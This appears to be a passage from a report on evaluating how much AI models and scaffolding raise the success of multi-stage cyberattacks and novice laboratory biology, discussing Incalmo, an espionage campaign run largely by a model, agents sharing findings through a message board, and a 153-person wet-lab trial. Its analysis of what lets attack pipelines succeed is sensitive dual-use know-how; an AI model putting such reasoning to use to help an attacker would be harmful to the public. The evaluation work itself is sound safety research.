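A model that fails to join the steps on its own may still be unsafe. With Incalmo, models that had almost always failed often reached at least one target. Agents can also help one another. In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents shared findings through a common message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

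But someone has to supply the missing skills. Incalmo contains about 8,000 lines of code, and its designers had to know which tasks to combine and what information to store. The espionage group needed people who could build a framework and recognise a false result. A novice may be unable to do either, so the need for these skills remains a barrier.

The barrier is lower for anyone who can obtain a finished software layer. Singer and colleagues made Incalmo open source so that others could check their work and test their own defences. But the layer has to suit the pathway. Software that tracks machines on a network would not help to recognise a failed laboratory culture.

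An attack can be large even if the model still needs some human help. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have required a team of about ten people. A person who reviewed three hours of the model's work in ten minutes could in principle supervise 18 such jobs at once, though real supervisors would need breaks and make mistakes.

Better integration skills in the model would still help a well-equipped group. Its framework would need less maintenance, its operators would spend less time checking false claims, and the system could adapt when an attack took a route the software wasn't designed to handle.

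### Reporting the scaffold and the human help

A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold and a particular amount of human help. The scaffold made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. The table shows the effects of scaffolding and human help separately for agent B from the six-stage model. Agent B's component scores stay at 90% throughout.

| Help for agent B | *h* | *d* | *r* | Success over six stages |
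|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Software that carries results forward | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 53% |
| The same software, and a reviewer who points out failures | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 68% |
| The same software, and a reviewer who also helps with repairs | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 89% |

All four success rates would be correct, but they measure different things. The first is for agent B working alone, and the last is for an actor with good software and an expert. Someone who read only "agent B completed 89% of its projects" might wrongly conclude that it could do so without the software or the expert.

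To prevent this, an evaluator should report:

- which tasks the software performs, and whether anyone adapted it to the test
- where the system keeps its state, and who decides what to save
- whether the model, the software or a person chooses the next step
- how often people intervene, how long they take and what information they add

Having a person involved doesn't guarantee useful help. In their first set of tests, Singer and colleagues also tried PentestGPT, a system that suggests actions for a human operator to carry out. They followed its concrete suggestions without adding their own judgement, and it obtained no targets on any of the ten networks. An expert operator might have rejected bad suggestions and supplied missing ones, but then the result would partly have measured the expert's skill.

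An experiment could measure these contributions separately. Evaluators would run the same model on the same path with ordinary tools, then add software that stores its state, and finally add a reviewer. Some reviewers could only approve or reject its results, while others could also explain what was wrong. Both groups would include novices and experts, all working under the same time limit. If novices improved the results as much as experts did, almost anyone with the software could make up for the model's weak integration skills. If only experts improved them, that weakness would still protect against actors without expert help.

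## Laboratory work in which early mistakes surface late

A language model that helps with laboratory work needs a person to handle the samples, look at them and report what happened. The work is slow, and many steps can fail without any sign at the time. A baker who kills the yeast with water that is too hot has the same problem. The dough looks normal at first, but hours later it has not risen. Old yeast or a cold kitchen could also explain the failure, and the baker has to start again with fresh flour and wait just as long.

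Discovering a failure late lowers the chance of finishing on time, even if every step is as reliable as before. Suppose a project has three steps of one week each and a limit of eight weeks. The first step works half the time, and the other two always work. If a failure of the first step shows at the end of the first week, there is time for six attempts at that step, and the chance of finishing is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. If it shows only at the end of the third week, there is time for two attempts, and the chance falls to 75%. A component test of the first step would give 50% in both cases. Better planning could raise the 75% to 94% without better technique, by starting two batches at once on each attempt.

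### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest published trial of AI help with such work ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

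Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. They had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The three core tasks, out of five, were keeping cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Each ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

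| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

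The researchers chose success at all three core tasks as the main outcome before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded at all three, compared with five of the 76 without. The difference was not significant.

Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI help raises success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32-fold (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, so a modest benefit is the best guess but is far from established.

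### Why gains on single tasks may not reach the end

If AI help multiplied the success rate of each of the three core tasks by 1.4, and the tasks were independent, it would multiply the rate of completing all three by 1.4³, or about 2.7. For two reasons, AI help could have produced real gains on single tasks in the trial without those gains compounding in this way.

One is that the task with the largest increase in successful participants wasn't the bottleneck. With models, 53 people kept their cells alive, compared with 42 without. But only 12 people with models assembled the DNA correctly, compared with 14 without. The many people who failed at assembly couldn't complete all three tasks, even if they kept their cells alive.

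The other reason is that the tasks weren't independent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the overall rates gives the wrong answer here because participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt the virus task. Everyone who completed the virus task had therefore completed at least two of the three. If DNA assembly had been unrelated to the virus task, about four people across both groups would have completed all three, but nine did.

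Some participants were probably better at laboratory work. People with higher scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning, for example, were more likely to keep their cells alive. If the same few people tend to pass every task, a model can help many others with one task without much changing the number who complete them all.

Partial progress gives some evidence that the models helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an advantage at the start of a task can reappear at every later step. People with models also succeeded with cells about six days earlier on average, which would matter in a project with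 a deadline.

### Too few successes to settle the question

Four people succeeded with AI help and five without it, so two more successes with AI help would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters, asked separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

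A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. If AI help raised the success rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, a 1.4-fold increase, a trial would need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* had a similar problem in a study of people attempting simulated attacks, because almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI.

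The laboratory trial is more informative about large effects. Its pooled estimate suggests that these models are unlikely to give these users more than a 2.6-fold gain on a typical task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed forecasters about a fivefold gain in a future trial, which they associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 models probably fell well short of a fivefold gain, at least for beginners working alone.

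Even the main outcome measured success on three component tests with few real handoffs between them, not end-to-end success. For safety, the researchers made the tasks biologically separate, so the product of one was mostly not the starting material for the next. They also supplied the laboratory and equipment. Hong and colleagues say the results don't show whether anyone could complete a whole project. The 5.2% and 6.6% figures probably overstate how many participants could have done so, because a joined project would have added ways to fail.

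### A wrong choice that looked like a right one

The trial included one good example of an early mistake that surfaced late. Before assembling the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested pieces, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people later succeeded, so most failures seemed to come from poor laboratory technique.

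In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, checked what participants had actually used. Many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks from each person's last attempt give a different picture:

| Stage reached, of 77 people with models | Original count | Reanalysis |
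|---|---|---|
| Requested pieces | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

A person with the wrong pieces could do every later step perfectly and still fail. A test of the finished DNA could reveal that something was wrong, but only after the person had done the laboratory work. Like a component test with a loose answer key, the original count recorded a pass at the step where the project had already failed.

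The corrected counts raise the success rate for the hands-on work from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The true rate for the whole group may be lower, since people who chose badly might also have been worse in the laboratory. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task, twice the actual number. But only 14 people with models completed the virus task, so at most 14 could have completed all three.

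The models contributed to these mistakes by giving wrong advice, and the beginners often couldn't tell it was wrong. According to Hong and colleagues, novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. In the six-stage model, the weak point would be *d*, the chance that someone notices a failure.

The models also had little chance of detecting problems themselves, because they had only the information participants gave them. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although the researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude. Every exchange between the laboratory and the model is a handoff, and if the person leaves out an odd-looking sample because it seems unimportant, the model can't detect it.

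### Plans on paper

Laboratory trials take months, so developers mostly rely on written tests. In 2025, Epoch AI found that automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such questions test separate pieces of knowledge. Long-form tasks come closer to testing integration because they require one coherent plan that covers many stages.

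AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains how the institute scores models' plans. Two AI models grade each plan from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the plan lacks at least one essential component. Scientists then tried some of the plans in a laboratory to check the scores. Models first produced workable plans in late 2024.

Anthropic also includes long-form virology tasks in its system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. That conclusion draws on many evaluations in several fields, so it doesn't measure how well the model plans laboratory work.

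A long-form task tests part of sequencing, because the writer has to put the stages in a workable order and make sure each one produces what a later one needs. Models can find this difficult. When AISI asked agents to design a piece of DNA on a computer, the agents could find the parts even when the instructions didn't name them, but they struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the parts in the wrong order.

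AI help has a much clearer effect on written plans than on laboratory results. AISI found that non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had written a workable plan, about 54% of the group with models would have done so. AISI's study and the laboratory trial used different people and tasks, so the contrast between them is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much of the difficulty comes after the plan is finished.

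A written plan is finished before anything has gone wrong. It can include instructions for what to do if the cells die, but someone still has to notice that they are dying, perhaps on a day with no scheduled inspection. It can allow three days for a step without showing what its writer would do if the step took five and delayed two others. It also can't show whether the writer would discard two weeks' work and start over, or continue with a doubtful sample because of the effort already put into it. The shop agents faced similar choices when the cost of an early decision appeared only later in their accounts.

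A long-form task could include some of this if the tester revealed the results in instalments. The model would write a plan, receive a week's observations, revise the plan and continue after a context reset. Some observations would contain an unannounced fault, and others would show harmless variation so that the tester could count false alarms. This would test, at little cost, whether the model notices faults, reschedules and repeats earlier work. But the tester would still decide what the model observed, and choosing what to observe is often the hardest part of laboratory work.

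### Troubleshooting after someone has noticed the trouble

Models do very well on questions about experiments that have gone wrong. On such questions in biology, AISI's human experts scored 44%, while the best models scored just above 80%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts on questions that included photographs. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, but it didn't give them a significant advantage.

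Like the error-recovery tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, these questions begin after someone has noticed the failure, so the scores are weak evidence of the ability to detect one. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench comes a little closer to testing detection. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes it as 100 tasks with raw data from routine experiments, a kind of work that involves failures, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An agent that reads such data well has a better chance of noticing a silent failure, if someone has made the right measurement.

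Deciding what to do next is a separate difficulty. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. For each decision, an agent received the records that existed at the time and had to choose the next step. The grading criteria were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

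A one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge, much as the word "Wait" helped models correct errors they had overlooked. This is evidence of a weakness in replanning, but the sample is small, with 20 tasks and one attempt at each. A laboratory's own decision is also an imperfect standard for grading the agents, since another experiment might have worked just as well.

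AISI reports more encouraging results from its own laboratory studies. Beginners succeeded at difficult tasks with AI help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but the report gives no success rates. Heavy users may have done better because they were more motivated or stayed in the experiment longer. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they kept their cells alive, although their estimate was too uncertain to rule one out.

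### What a newer trial would have to join

All the models in the trial are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to find a larger benefit. This is plausible for the choice of DNA pieces, where a correct answer would have saved many people a wasted attempt. It is less certain for hands-on work, where a trial would have to show how much the better advice helps.

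Inexperience may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on it. The trial gives them some support, since 55% of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor. But few beginners in the trial could do three such tasks within eight weeks, even with most of the handoffs removed.

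GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials about every six months, and says a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost. It also says nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory that a real beginner would lack, but they also had a fixed timetable and couldn't ask another person for help.

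Repeating the study with newer models would show whether their advice has improved, but it would provide little evidence about integration if the tasks were still separate. A better design would use a harmless project whose stages depend on one another. Half of the participants would continue with whatever they had produced, and the other half would receive a sound sample at the start of each stage. The difference in later success would measure how much earlier mistakes affect later stages. The organisers would also secretly test every sample as soon as it was made, to record how many days passed before the participant or the model detected a problem.
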